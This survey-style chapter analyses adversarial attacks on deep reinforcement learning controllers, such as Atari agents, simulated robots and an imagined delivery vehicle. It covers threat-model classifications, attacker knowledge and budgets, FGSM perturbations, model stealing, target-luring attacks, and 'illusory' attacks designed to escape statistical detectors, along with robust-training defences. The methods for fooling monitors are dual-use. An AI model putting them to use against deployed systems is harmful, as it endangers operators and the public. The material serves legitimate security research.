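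### One attack, several classes

Researchers classify the same attack in different ways. Ilahi and colleagues sort attacks by which part of the learning pipeline they affect (state, action, reward or model), and divide "state" into observations, environment, training data and sensors. Wu and colleagues use the same four main classes but divide "state" only into observations and environment. Lei, Ye and colleagues, in *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, use state, action, environment and reward. In their driving example, an environmental attack changes the car's perception of its surroundings, which McMahan and colleagues would call an observation attack.

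Two cases test these schemes. In one, an attacker forges satellite signals while the vehicle is training, and the software uses the position both as an observation and to calculate the reward. In the other, an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign so that the network misreads it. Applying each scheme's definitions gives the following results:

| Classification | Forged satellite signal during training | Sticker on a road sign |
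|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Sensors and reward signal | Environment |
| Ilahi and colleagues | State (sensors) and reward | State (environment) |
| Wu and colleagues | State (observations) and reward | State (environment) |
| Lei and colleagues | Environment and reward | Environment |
| McMahan and colleagues | Observation and reward | State or observation, depending on what the model counts as part of the state |
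| Demontis and colleagues | Observation and reward | Environment |

A single forged position affects both the observation and the reward, so the attacker needs access to only one channel and can't choose the two effects independently. Every scheme in the table can record both effects, but the separate labels could suggest that the attacker needs access to two channels. If the reward depends on how much closer the vehicle has come since the last step, a constant error of 30 m towards the destination produces false progress only when it begins. To earn a false reward at every step, the attacker must keep increasing the error, which widens the gap between the satellite fix and the wheel sensors and makes the attack easier to detect. Once the weights are frozen, the same forged signal affects only the observation.

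Whether the sticker changes the state or only the observation depends on how the modeller defines the state. If the state includes the sign's appearance, the attacker has changed the state and the camera records the change accurately. If the state includes only the positions of objects and the legal speed limit, the sticker has changed only the observation. Both definitions are valid, but only the first helps the operator choose a defence, because it shows that the camera is working correctly. Checking the camera feed for tampering will therefore find nothing, and a second camera will record the same sticker. Comparing the sign with a stored map could catch the problem.

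Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, instead classify attacks on multi-agent systems by attack vector, or how the attacker carries out the attack. This has the advantage of starting with what the attacker does, such as forging a signal or placing a sticker, before identifying which variable changes. But their survey covers only attacks on trained systems during execution, so it excludes the false reward. In the version published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, they emphasise that an attack's effects spread over time and between agents. This matters for classification because a message, for example, is part of both the sender's output and the receiver's observation.

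It seems best for a threat model to record separately where the attacker makes a change and which quantities become false as a result. A forged satellite signal enters through the receiver and makes the position false, and during training it also makes the reward false. A sticker placed in the street may leave every measurement accurate, so that the error arises only when the network interprets the image.

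The surveys also disagree about how to classify attacks that researchers have tested. Behzadan and Munir classify their 2017 attack on Pong as a change to observations, since the attacker altered pixels on their way to the controller. Demontis and colleagues classify it as a change to the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues developed attacks that alter both rewards and how the environment responds to actions. Ilahi and colleagues classify this work as an attack on reward alone, Wu and colleagues as an attack on state and reward, and Demontis and colleagues as an attack on reward, action and state.

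Surveys can agree on an attack's class but disagree on the rest of the threat model. All three surveys list Lee and colleagues' attacks on a controller's actions under "action". Ilahi and colleagues, who list them under the name Yeow, describe them as white-box attacks during training, meaning that the attacker knows the controller's internals. Wu and colleagues also place them during training but call them black-box, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the internals. Demontis and colleagues list them as white-box attacks on trained controllers. Counting entries in survey tables is therefore an unreliable way to judge how thoroughly researchers have studied a threat.

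### The empty cells of the 2018 table

Behzadan and Munir sorted the attacks published by 2018 by phase, by white-box or black-box knowledge, and by whether the attacker changed the observation, state or reward. Three of the twelve cells were empty, all of them for attacks during training. Later work has filled them all:

| Empty cell in 2018 | Later attack | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
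| White-box change to the state | Xu and colleagues alter how the world responds to actions | Grid worlds |
| Black-box change to the state | The same attack, transferred to victims whose internals the attacker does not know | Grid worlds |
| Black-box change to the reward | The Policy Contrast Attack makes good behaviour in recorded data look bad | Recorded data from simulated robots |

Wu and colleagues describe all these attacks, as well as one by Bector and colleagues that steers a whole group of learners by changing their shared surroundings. This attack again needs no knowledge of the learners' internals and takes place in a grid world, a simple map where an agent moves between squares and the experimenter can rewrite the rules at will. These results show that such attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could use them against a vehicle that trains in a well-protected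 simulator, let alone on a street.

Some of the table cells that were full in 2018 were less well supported than they looked. The table lists work by Han and colleagues under changes to the reward of a trained controller. According to the paper's text, their reward-flipping attack took place during training, and their attacks after training deceived the software that detects infected computers on a network. The table also lists the ramming vehicle in TORCS as black-box, although the text describes it as white-box.

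The table had no columns for actuators or experience memory, although the paper listed both as components. Lee and colleagues helped fill the gap for actuators by testing attacks on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated walking robot. Ilahi and colleagues report that, in these tests, planning the interference over several steps did more damage than minimising the reward one step at a time.

Attacks on training records are harder to find in the surveys. Kiourti and colleagues planted hidden behaviour by modifying 0.025 per cent of the training data. Ilahi and colleagues list this attack under "state", while Demontis and colleagues list it as a change to observations and rewards. None of the three later surveys gives experience memory its own column. A developer who wants to know how an attacker could exploit write access to the memory must therefore search the entries for states, actions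 and rewards, and work out which attacks could operate on stored records.

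## What an attacker knows, can do and can afford

An attacker who can rewrite the delivery vehicle's camera feed must still choose what to put in it, compute that in time and avoid detection. Attackers can be strong in one dimension of capability and weak in another, so a threat model should describe each separately: knowledge of the agent, knowledge of the environment, access to each channel, timing, computing power, budget, need for stealth, and aim.

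Behzadan and Munir distinguish knowledge of the agent, such as its weights, training algorithm and reward function, from knowledge of the environment, such as how the world responds to an action. A former employee may have the weight file without knowing which streets are closed today, and a rival courier may know only the streets. In Pong, an attacker who knows the rules and sees every move can predict the coming frames and plan a series of alterations. Knowing the rules perfectly may not be enough to plan ahead if the attacker sees only some of the moves.

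An attacker can also have read access without write access, or write access without read access. A person who films the vehicle from the pavement can read its actions but can't write to anything. A person who dazzles its camera with a laser can change the observation without reading it. Passive attacks, such as copying the policy, need only read access.

Timing covers whether the attacker acts during training or deployment, and how much time it has within a single step. In Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on the Pong controller, the attacker had to alter each frame before the controller received it. To do this, it had to predict the frame, work faster than the controller sampled the screen, or delay the frame. The controller sampled the screen eight times a second, which left at most 125 milliseconds per frame.

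Computing power determines whether an attacker can meet such a deadline. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that nudges each input value up and then down, querying the victim's network each time to measure the effect. This takes two queries per value. The Pong controller's input was four frames of 80 × 80 pixels, or 25,600 values, so altering one input would take 51,200 queries. At a millisecond each, that is 51 seconds, about 400 times too long. Pan and colleagues rate this method too slow for real-time use. They speed it up by concentrating on areas of the image that have a strong effect and by reusing an alteration on later frames that look similar.

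Whether an attack is stealthy depends on who or what is monitoring for it. Software that predicts each frame from earlier ones may detect a change too small for a passenger to see, so limiting the size of the changes doesn't by itself make an attack stealthy.

The attacker's aim determines what knowledge, capabilities and resources the attack requires. Lowering the return may take only one bad action at the right moment, but steering the vehicle to a chosen street requires predicting many steps ahead. Teaching the vehicle a chosen policy requires write access during training.

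### Four attackers under one label

Most authors summarize this knowledge with the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they define them differently. Demontis and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who have no internal knowledge and can only observe inputs and outputs. They use "grey-box" for partial knowledge, and they include the reward function and the training algorithm in what an attacker might know about the model. In their 2018 paper, Behzadan and Munir instead call an attack white-box if the attacker knows enough about the agent to craft malicious inputs precisely, and black-box otherwise. Under that definition, the label depends partly on how good the attacker's methods are, since a better method needs less information.

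The attacker in the 2017 Pong attack knows the reward function and trains a replica DQN, which presupposes knowing that the victim is also a DQN. Behzadan and Munir treat the attack as black-box, but it is grey-box by Demontis and colleagues' definitions. Behzadan and Munir also describe the attacker inconsistently. In 2017 the attacker didn't know the exact architecture. In 2018 they listed the architecture among the things the attacker knows, then treated it as unknown later in the same description.

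The ramming vehicle in TORCS, which they label both white-box and black-box, has a similar problem. They explain that this attack needs access to the trained policy but not necessarily to its parameters. Pan and colleagues would call that black-box, a term they use both for attackers who can query the network without seeing inside it and for attackers who can't query it at all.

Two further studies use the same label. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider eavesdroppers who have no access to the victim's environment. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, consider a thief who wants to copy the policy. Listing what each attacker has shows how little the label conveys:

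| What the attacker has | Behzadan and Munir, 2017 | Pan and colleagues, query attack | Inkawhich and colleagues, least-informed eavesdropper | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | No | No |
| Architecture | A guess from the type of input | No | No | No |
| Training algorithm | Yes | No | No | No, but infers it |
| Reward function | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes, through the environment |
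| Copy of the environment | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Victim's outputs | Chosen actions | Scores for the possible actions | None | Chosen actions |
| Write access | Observations, in training | Observations, in deployment | Observations, in deployment | None |

A list like this is longer than a label, but a developer can use it to choose defences. Keeping the weights secret would stop none of the four. Releasing only the chosen action, without the scores behind it, would block the query attack as Pan and colleagues describe it. Keeping the simulator private would hinder the thief but not the eavesdropper.

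### Budgets in numbers

Most budgets limit the difference between the true observation o and the altered one o†. The two usual limits are

‖o† − o‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖o† − o‖₂ ≤ ε

An L∞ limit caps the change to any single value, while an L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The controllers that Inkawhich and colleagues attacked take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1. In one illustration, they set the limit, ε, to 0.03 for L∞ and 2.4 for L2. The L∞ limit lets the attacker shift every pixel by about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Under the L2 limit, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by only about 0.014 (2.4 / √28,224), but could instead turn five pixels from black to white. A figure for ε therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the inputs.

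Behzadan and Munir add limits on the number of pixels altered per frame and on how often the attacker may alter a frame. Attacks on training need a poisoning rate, the share of records that the attacker changes. Suppose the vehicle makes a ten-minute trip with ten decisions a second, or 6,000 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, after a training run of 1.5 million steps, about as many as the Pong controller needed:

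| Budget | Limit | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | ε = 0.03 on any value | 7 of 255 brightness steps |
| Pixels per frame | 50 | 0.7 per cent of the 7,056 pixels |
| Frequency | One frame in 20 | 300 frames in the trip |
| Poisoning rate | 0.1 per cent | 1,500 training records |

The wording of the frequency limit determines how many frames in a row the attacker can alter. If it caps the average over the trip at 5 per cent, the attacker can alter 300 in a row and control the vehicle's visual input for 30 seconds. If it allows one frame in each block of 20, the attacker can alter at most two in a row, the last frame of one block and the first of the next.

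The number of decisions an attacker can affect also depends on where they alter the input. Many controllers act on a stack of the last four frames, so a frame altered at the camera stays in the input for four decisions. Altering one frame in 20 there affects up to 1,200 of the 6,000 decisions. Altering one stack in 20 just before it enters the network affects only 300.

A poisoning rate is ambiguous in the same way. Behzadan and Munir report that Han and colleagues, whose attack flips the sign of rewards, limited it to 5 per cent of the experiences at each training step. In a batch of 32, that allows one. An attacker who corrupts 5 per cent of all stored experiences gets an average of 1.6 into each batch but can't choose which ones the DQN samples. The first attacker can pick the most damaging experience in every batch, but needs inner-loop access, the ability to alter each training step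 as it happens.

### When one attacker is stronger than another

One attacker is at least as strong as another if the first can do everything the second can. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sets of attacks open to the two attackers, G the return and π the policy. If N₂ is contained in N₁, then

min over ν in N₁ of E[G | π, ν] ≤ min over ν in N₂ of E[G | π, ν]

A floor on return that a developer has proved against the stronger attacker therefore also holds against the weaker one. The reverse doesn't follow.

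Inkawhich and colleagues define four eavesdroppers who can all rewrite the observations but differ in what else they can read. S reads only the observations, SR reads the observations and rewards, SA reads the observations and actions, and SRA reads all three. SRA is at least as strong as the other three eavesdroppers, and SR and SA are each at least as strong as S. But SR and SA can't be ranked against each other, because each reads something that the other doesn't.

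Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which runs the policy and returns commands on a separate channel. Encrypting the commands reduces SA to S but leaves SR unchanged. Testing that defence against SA would show an improvement, but would not show whether it works against SR.

Budgets can be just as hard to rank. Suppose one attacker can change every pixel by 0.01, and another can change any ten pixels by any amount. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood may erase ten scattered dots but leave much of a faint pattern across the whole image, so it could pass a test against the second attacker and still fail against the first.

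The ranking applies to the best attack each attacker could launch, which a tester may not have found. Inkawhich and colleagues compared a one-step method of calculating alterations with one that refines them over several steps. The multi-step method gave unimpressive results, perhaps because it tailored the alterations too closely to the attacker's own model. Running the weaker attacker's methods is therefore worthwhile even when testing against a stronger attacker.

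### What an attacker can learn by watching

Passive attacks give an attacker knowledge needed for later attacks. In Chen and colleagues' study of model stealing, the attacker can run the victim agent in its normal environment and see the states and actions, but knows nothing about the agent's network or training.

The thief starts by identifying the victim's training algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained 50 models with each of five algorithms in the same environment as the victim. They recorded 50 action sequences from each model and trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. In Cart-Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54 per cent for one algorithm to 99 per cent for PPO.

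The average is probably a little too high, because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random between training and testing, and sequences from the same model could appear in both. Testing the classifier on victims that they trained with different settings is fairer. Its average accuracy was then 78 to 80 per cent when they changed the learning rate or the length of training, and 71.6 per cent when they added a layer to the network.

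The thief then trains a copy by *imitation learning*, that is, from an expert's behaviour rather than from rewards. One network proposes actions, and a second is trained to distinguish them from the victim's. Training continues until the second network can no longer do this reliably. In an example with PPO, the first round of training produced a poor copy, and the second produced one that matched the victim's full reward. When the victim and the copy used different algorithms, the copy never matched the victim.

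Matching the reward in Cart-Pole is weak evidence of theft, since many well-trained controllers balance the pole equally well. The copy's action probabilities are more informative, and on 97 per cent of states they differed from the victim's by less than 0.05 (0 means identical). That threshold is loose, because if the paper's formula uses natural logarithms, two policies that choose the same action with probabilities of 50 and 71 per cent would meet it. However, a model trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved much less like the victim, so the copy had learned more than how to do the task.

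Chen and colleagues' copies performed as well as the watermarked originals in normal operation but did not reproduce the *watermark*, an unusual sequence of states in which the policy takes prescribed actions. Some owners add a watermark so that they can later prove the policy is theirs, and copying removed that protection.

The attacker has to train the 250 models only once for each environment, but each stolen copy then takes about as much work as training a new controller. A competitor who only wants a working controller could train one with the same effort, without stealing. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants this particular policy, for instance to find out where it fails.

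*How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) reported attacks that recover information about the training environment from a trained policy, although Demontis and colleagues later described policy copying as the only kind of privacy attack published against reinforcement learning. These attacks are possible because a policy learns to avoid the walls and dead ends of its training environment. In one attack, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, reconstructed the map of a grid world from the policy. In the other, the attacker had several candidate environments and worked out which one the developer had used. The study reports high accuracy, but the reconstruction relied on constraints on what the map could look like. A real attacker might have such constraints for a town with public maps, but probably not for the inside of a private plant.

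In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular recording was part of the training data. Demontis and colleagues name it as a subject for future research because it could expose sensitive driving data. For the delivery firm, it might reveal that the vehicle was trained on footage of a certain house. Accuracy figures for such attacks can mislead when few of the candidate recordings were used in training. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 recordings, the firm trained on 10 of them, and the method is right 90 per cent of the time both for recordings that were used and for those that were not. It flags 9 recordings correctly and 99 wrongly, so only one flag in 12 is right.

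### From a copy to an attack

An attacker who lacks the victim's weights can calculate alterations on a surrogate network and try them on the victim. This works when the two networks rely on similar features of the input, because a change that misleads one then tends to mislead the other. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70 per cent of the alterations they calculated for one Pong network also affected a second network with a similar architecture, trained on the same experience memory. To build a surrogate that similar to a real victim, an attacker would have to record the whole training run and guess the architecture well.

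Attacks transfer less well as the surrogate becomes less like the victim. Huang and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage when the attacker didn't know the training algorithm and its settings. Chen and colleagues found that alterations fooled Pong controllers more often when the surrogate used the same family of algorithm as the victim.

The simple network from the previous section shows how a larger budget can make up for a poor surrogate. There, an attacker who knew the sign of every weight could raise the estimate for pulling out by 5 with changes of 0.01 per pixel. If the surrogate has the right sign for only a share q of the weights, the rise is

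5 × (2q − 1)

The vehicle pulls out once the estimate has risen by more than 4.4. An attacker who gets the sign of the change right for every pixel needs changes of about 0.009 per pixel. One who gets three quarters of the signs right needs about 0.018, and one who gets 60 per cent right needs 0.044. An attacker who has the weights and a budget of 0.01 therefore can't be ranked against one who has a crude surrogate and a budget of 0.05.

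Training a surrogate controller normally requires access to the victim's environment. Inkawhich and colleagues studied an attacker without that access. They trained networks on related tasks, using only what an eavesdropper could read, and compared the results with those of an attacker who could train a surrogate in the same environment. The victims were DQN and PPO controllers for four Atari games. Because small random noise alone harmed ordinary controllers, the researchers trained the victims to tolerate it, so that any remaining damage would come from the calculated alterations.

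| What the eavesdropper reads | What the attacker's network learns to predict | Damage compared with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The next frame | Generally less, but about equal in the game Breakout |
| Observations and rewards | The discounted sum of future rewards | Generally needs larger changes to match it |
| Observations and actions | The victim's action | Comparable in all four games |

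Breakout is the exception because little on the screen moves except the paddle, which the victim controls, and the ball, whose path is predictable. Predicting the next frame there amounts to predicting the victim's next action.

An eavesdropper who reads everything can also choose when to attack. The attacker predicts the next frame for each possible action, estimates the future reward from each, and alters the observation only if the estimates differ widely. This did more damage than attacking at random moments, but less than timing the attack with a surrogate trained in the environment.

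The eavesdropper needs to watch for a long time. Inkawhich and colleagues collected 100,000 observations at a time, trained on each set for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If each iteration is one batch, they needed up to about 53 collections, or 5.3 million observations. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, the attacker would have to record it for about six days without a break to collect that many.

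Fan and colleagues' attack needed only 20 recorded episodes, but it also needed a matching simulator, which the eavesdropper doesn't have. These two attackers can't be ranked either. The comparison suggests that an attacker needs far fewer recordings if the developer releases a simulator.

### Are white-box attackers realistic?

Few outsiders will have complete knowledge of a company's controller. Demontis and colleagues call this white-box setting unrealistic and note that only a minority of the attacks on driving systems they reviewed work in realistic black-box settings. A developer who prepares for a white-box attacker may give up ordinary performance to prevent an attack that nobody could carry out.

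White-box tests put an upper bound on the damage only if they use the best possible white-box attack. Researchers, including Demontis and colleagues, usually defend these tests by saying that they estimate the worst case and so provide this bound. Pan and colleagues use white-box results as a ceiling against which to compare their own attacks. Behzadan and Munir describe experiments in which Pattanaik and colleagues attacked controllers for two simple simulated tasks. With the same full access, a search guided by a better measure of damage consistently did more harm than the standard one-step method, so earlier tests with the one-step method had not measured the worst case.

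The gap between white-box and black-box attackers can also be small. Behzadan and Munir report that Han and colleagues, who attacked software defending a computer network, found no significant difference in success between the two. Weights don't always stay secret. Pan and colleagues point out that a company may ship an executable copy of its agent to customers, and anyone who steals a delivery vehicle has the network that drives it.

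The objection is stronger for access to live data. Demontis and colleagues include the values of each observation, action and reward in what an attacker may know, alongside the weights. But an attacker needs to steal the weights only once, whereas following the observations requires access throughout the attack, and rewriting them requires still more access. The eavesdroppers in Inkawhich and colleagues' study know very little about the victim, yet all of them can rewrite every frame before it reaches the network. For the delivery vehicle, such an attacker may be less plausible than one who has stolen the complete weight file and uses paint to alter what the vehicle sees.

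A developer should therefore usually assume that the attacker has the weights, and decide what read and write access to assume for each channel based on what someone could reach.

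## Attacks on what the controller observes

The earliest attacks on a trained controller's observations, from 2017, alter each frame independently. Later attacks coordinate the changes over a whole episode, and some also keep the altered observations statistically similar to normal ones.

### One gradient step per frame

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues borrowed from research on image classifiers, shifts each pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction does more harm.

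The simple linear network described earlier shows why this works. Suppose it scores the delivery vehicle's preference for waiting over pulling out, using the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the score is 0.25, changing each pixel by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.28, to −0.03, and the vehicle pulls out. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

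A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how a loss J responds to each pixel:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the observation, θ the network's weights, y the policy's action probabilities and η the change to the observation. Huang and colleagues used a loss that increases as the probability of the policy's top action falls. The method therefore relies on the top action being a good one, and the attacker can't choose which action replaces it. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters that choice, so the gradient is nearly always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to calculate the attack, but didn't change the DQN itself.

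Huang et al. (2017), in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies*, attacked controllers for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained controllers for each game with DQN and two policy-gradient methods: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and A3C, which learns from several copies of the game at once. For each combination of game and method, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best and averaged the score over ten games. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. All three kinds of controller were vulnerable, especially the DQNs. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently reported that FGSM easily fooled an A3C controller for Pong.

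Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels, which is an L1 limit. This usually did the most damage. In Pong, the most effective change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. Concentrating the change helps a lot in a game where a few pixels show the ball, but it would not help in the linear example above, because every pixel there has a weight of the same size.

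### Choosing the moment and the destination

Altering every frame is wasteful, since most of Pong passes with the ball nowhere near the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a different group from the one that attacked the StarCraft II team, proposed to attack only when the victim has a strong preference:

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s), over the actions a

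The attacker alters the frame only when c(s) reaches a threshold, and does so in a way that makes the victim's least preferred action its most preferred. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25 per cent of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them.

The preference c is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong action would do. A policy may give 99 per cent probability to the slightly better of two lanes, but an attack at that moment would achieve little. For a DQN, c also depends on the units of the reward. If the Q-values for waiting and pulling out are 9 and 4.6, converting them to probabilities gives c = 0.98. If the developer divides all rewards by 100, c falls to 0.02, although the street is just as dangerous. The attacker would therefore have to tune the threshold to each victim.

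Lin and colleagues' second attack lures the victim to a state of the attacker's choosing. The attacker first trains a model to predict future frames of the game from a sequence of actions, which requires no information about the victim. At each step, the attack then works as follows:

1. It samples 2,000 action sequences and predicts the final frame of each.
2. It keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats.
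3. It alters the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. It plans again from the next frame, in case the victim did something else.

For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. A town street is more like those two games than like Pong. The targets were also fairly easy. Lin and colleagues generated them by taking random actions from the same starting point, so every target was reachable. An attacker who wants the delivery vehicle in a particular dead end has no guarantee that it can get there.

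### The attacker's own decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives these attacks a common formal model, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds B to the usual tuple, giving (S, A, B, R, P, γ), where B(s) is the set of false observations that the attacker may show in state s. The attacker ν picks one of them, the controller chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the reward and next state depend on that action and the true s. The model assumes that the controller would see the whole state without an attacker, so it doesn't cover cases where part of the state is already hidden, such as a cyclist behind a van.

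Once the developer has frozen the victim's weights, the victim is simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker has its own decision process, in which an "action" is a choice of false observation and the reward is the victim's loss. The victim's expected return under the best possible attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the true worst case. A computer can do this exactly in a small grid world, but with camera images there are too many states and false observations to list, so an attacker has to approximate.

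The V(s′) on the right is the return if the attack continues, which an attack that treats each step alone ignores. Suppose the vehicle reaches a junction where the victim's Q-values, which assume no further attack, are 10 for the main road, 8 for the quayside and 6 for the ring road. An attacker who minimises the Q-value sends the vehicle round the ring road, which has barriers, so further false observations can only lower the return to 5. On the quayside, one more false observation puts the vehicle in the water, for a return of −50. An attacker who plans ahead therefore chooses the quayside, despite its higher Q-value.

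The score that remains after a step-by-step attack is therefore not the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues show that, in this model, there may be no policy that is best in every state among those that use only the current observation, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the attacker always shows the controller the wrong state. The policy that is optimal without an attack then earns no reward, whereas one that picks actions at random still earns some because it ignores the observation.

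### Attackers that learn

An attacker who faces a decision process can solve it with reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses a method known as SA-RL, which trains a second network to output the false observation. This works when the observation is a dozen or so joint angles and speeds, but for an image, the attacker must learn to choose thousands of numbers at every step.

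Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021; not the group behind the one-step TORCS attack) split the attack into two parts in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* A "director" learns by reinforcement which way to push the victim's choice of action. An "actor", which needs no training, uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted observation that pushes that choice furthest in the director's chosen direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has few options to search. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director would produce the most damaging attack possible, although training may not find one. The attacker needs the victim's weights and must see its states, actions and rewards, but doesn't need to know the rules of the game.

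Against a DQN that wins Pong by the maximum of 21 points, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, the results were:

| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 21 |
| SA-RL | 20 |
| Huang and colleagues' objective | −10 |
| Director and actor | −21, the lowest possible |

SA-RL failed here because it had not learned a useful attack in the training time allowed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with only 17 readings, it did more damage than the director and actor. SA-RL cut the reward from 7,117 to −660, while the director and actor cut it to −356. The abstract's claim that the director and actor method "universally outperforms" the older ones is therefore too strong.

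These attackers all minimise the victim's reward, but an attacker may want something else. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker who minimises its reward keeps it away from the coins, but doesn't necessarily make it walk into a bomb. In *RAT*'s attack, people compare pairs of short recordings and choose the one closer to the behaviour they want. A model learns a reward from these choices. If it gives one recording a total reward of 3 and another 1, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent. The attacker trains a policy on this reward to demonstrate the wanted behaviour, and learns to change the victim's observations, by at most ε, so that the victim's actions match the policy's.

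Bai and colleagues report that this attack induced chosen behaviours in simulated robots better than earlier attacks did, without using the victim's training reward. The attack matters most for operators who monitor performance. Liu and colleagues had already shown, with a speeding car, that reward can rise while safety falls sharply, and this attack also lets the adversary choose how the system becomes unsafe.

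Research in 2026 has extended these attacks to *world models*, networks that predict the consequences of actions so that a controller can plan. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the network's weights and can change each input value by up to ε. One of its attacks makes the network's internal summary of an image resemble that of a different state, so the controller plans from the wrong state. Another distorts the predicted effect of the chosen action.

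### Attacks that leave the statistics alone

A limit on ε doesn't stop monitoring software from noticing odd observations. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit this oddness directly.

Suppose a street is blocked on one trip in three, and the vehicle chooses its route from a camera image of the entrance. An attacker who always makes a blocked entrance look clear and a clear one look blocked will make the street appear blocked on two trips in three. A monitor can detect this by comparing the observed rate with the normal one. After 20 trips, the recorded observations would typically be about 100 times more probable under the attack than without it.

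Now suppose the attacker shows the street as clear whenever it is blocked, but as blocked only half the time when it is clear. Since the street is clear on ⅔ of trips, it looks blocked on ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of them, as before. The vehicle is wrong about the street on two trips in three, and no test on its observations of the street can reveal the attack. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' version of this example, this attack reduces the victim's return from 1 to 1/6, while an attack that doesn't avoid detection reduces it to 0.

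For longer tasks, they compare the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions with and without the attack:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ

Here ρ is the distribution of sequences that the victim experiences normally, and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how well any test could tell them apart, and κ is the attacker's limit on this divergence. At κ = 0, the best possible test does no better than guessing. The paper writes ε for this limit, which is unrelated to the size of the changes to the image, and those changes can be large. In the experiments, these attacks were much harder for automated detectors to find than earlier ones, and a small study suggested the same for human observers.

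The attacker must know how the world normally behaves, track everything the victim has seen and done, and control the observations throughout. The guarantee also covers only what the victim observes through the channel the attacker controls. In the street example, a bumper switch that the attacker can't reach would detect the barrier, and a manager who counts deliveries would see the number fall. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend defences in the hardware and the wider system as well as better detectors.

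### Training a controller to resist

The simplest form of the obvious defence, attacking the controller while it trains, fails badly. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with half of the training steps under attack. The resulting controller earned a reward of only 174 even without an attack, against 3,168 for ordinary PPO. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to the way an attack's effects build up over an episode. A strong attack can make the task impossible and leave the controller nothing to learn from, while a weak one does not make it robust.

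Zhang and colleagues instead propose *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the training loss. For each state the controller visits, the training program searches B(s) for the observation that changes the action most, and penalises the size of that change. With a budget of 0.075 on Hopper's normalised sensor readings, one version of this method earned 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the worst of five attacks, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO. A DQN trained this way for Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under attack with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, while the ordinary DQN lost every point.

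Such scores hold only for the attacks that produced them. When Sun and colleagues turned their director and actor on the regularised Hopper controller, its reward fell to 856. The difference is greater for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, here with a budget of 0.15:

| How the controller was trained | No attack | Step-by-step attack | SA-RL | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
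| With regularisation | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| In turns with an SA-RL attacker, plus regularisation | 5,359 | 5,240 | 3,765 | 220 |
| In turns with a director and actor | 5,469 | 5,328 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

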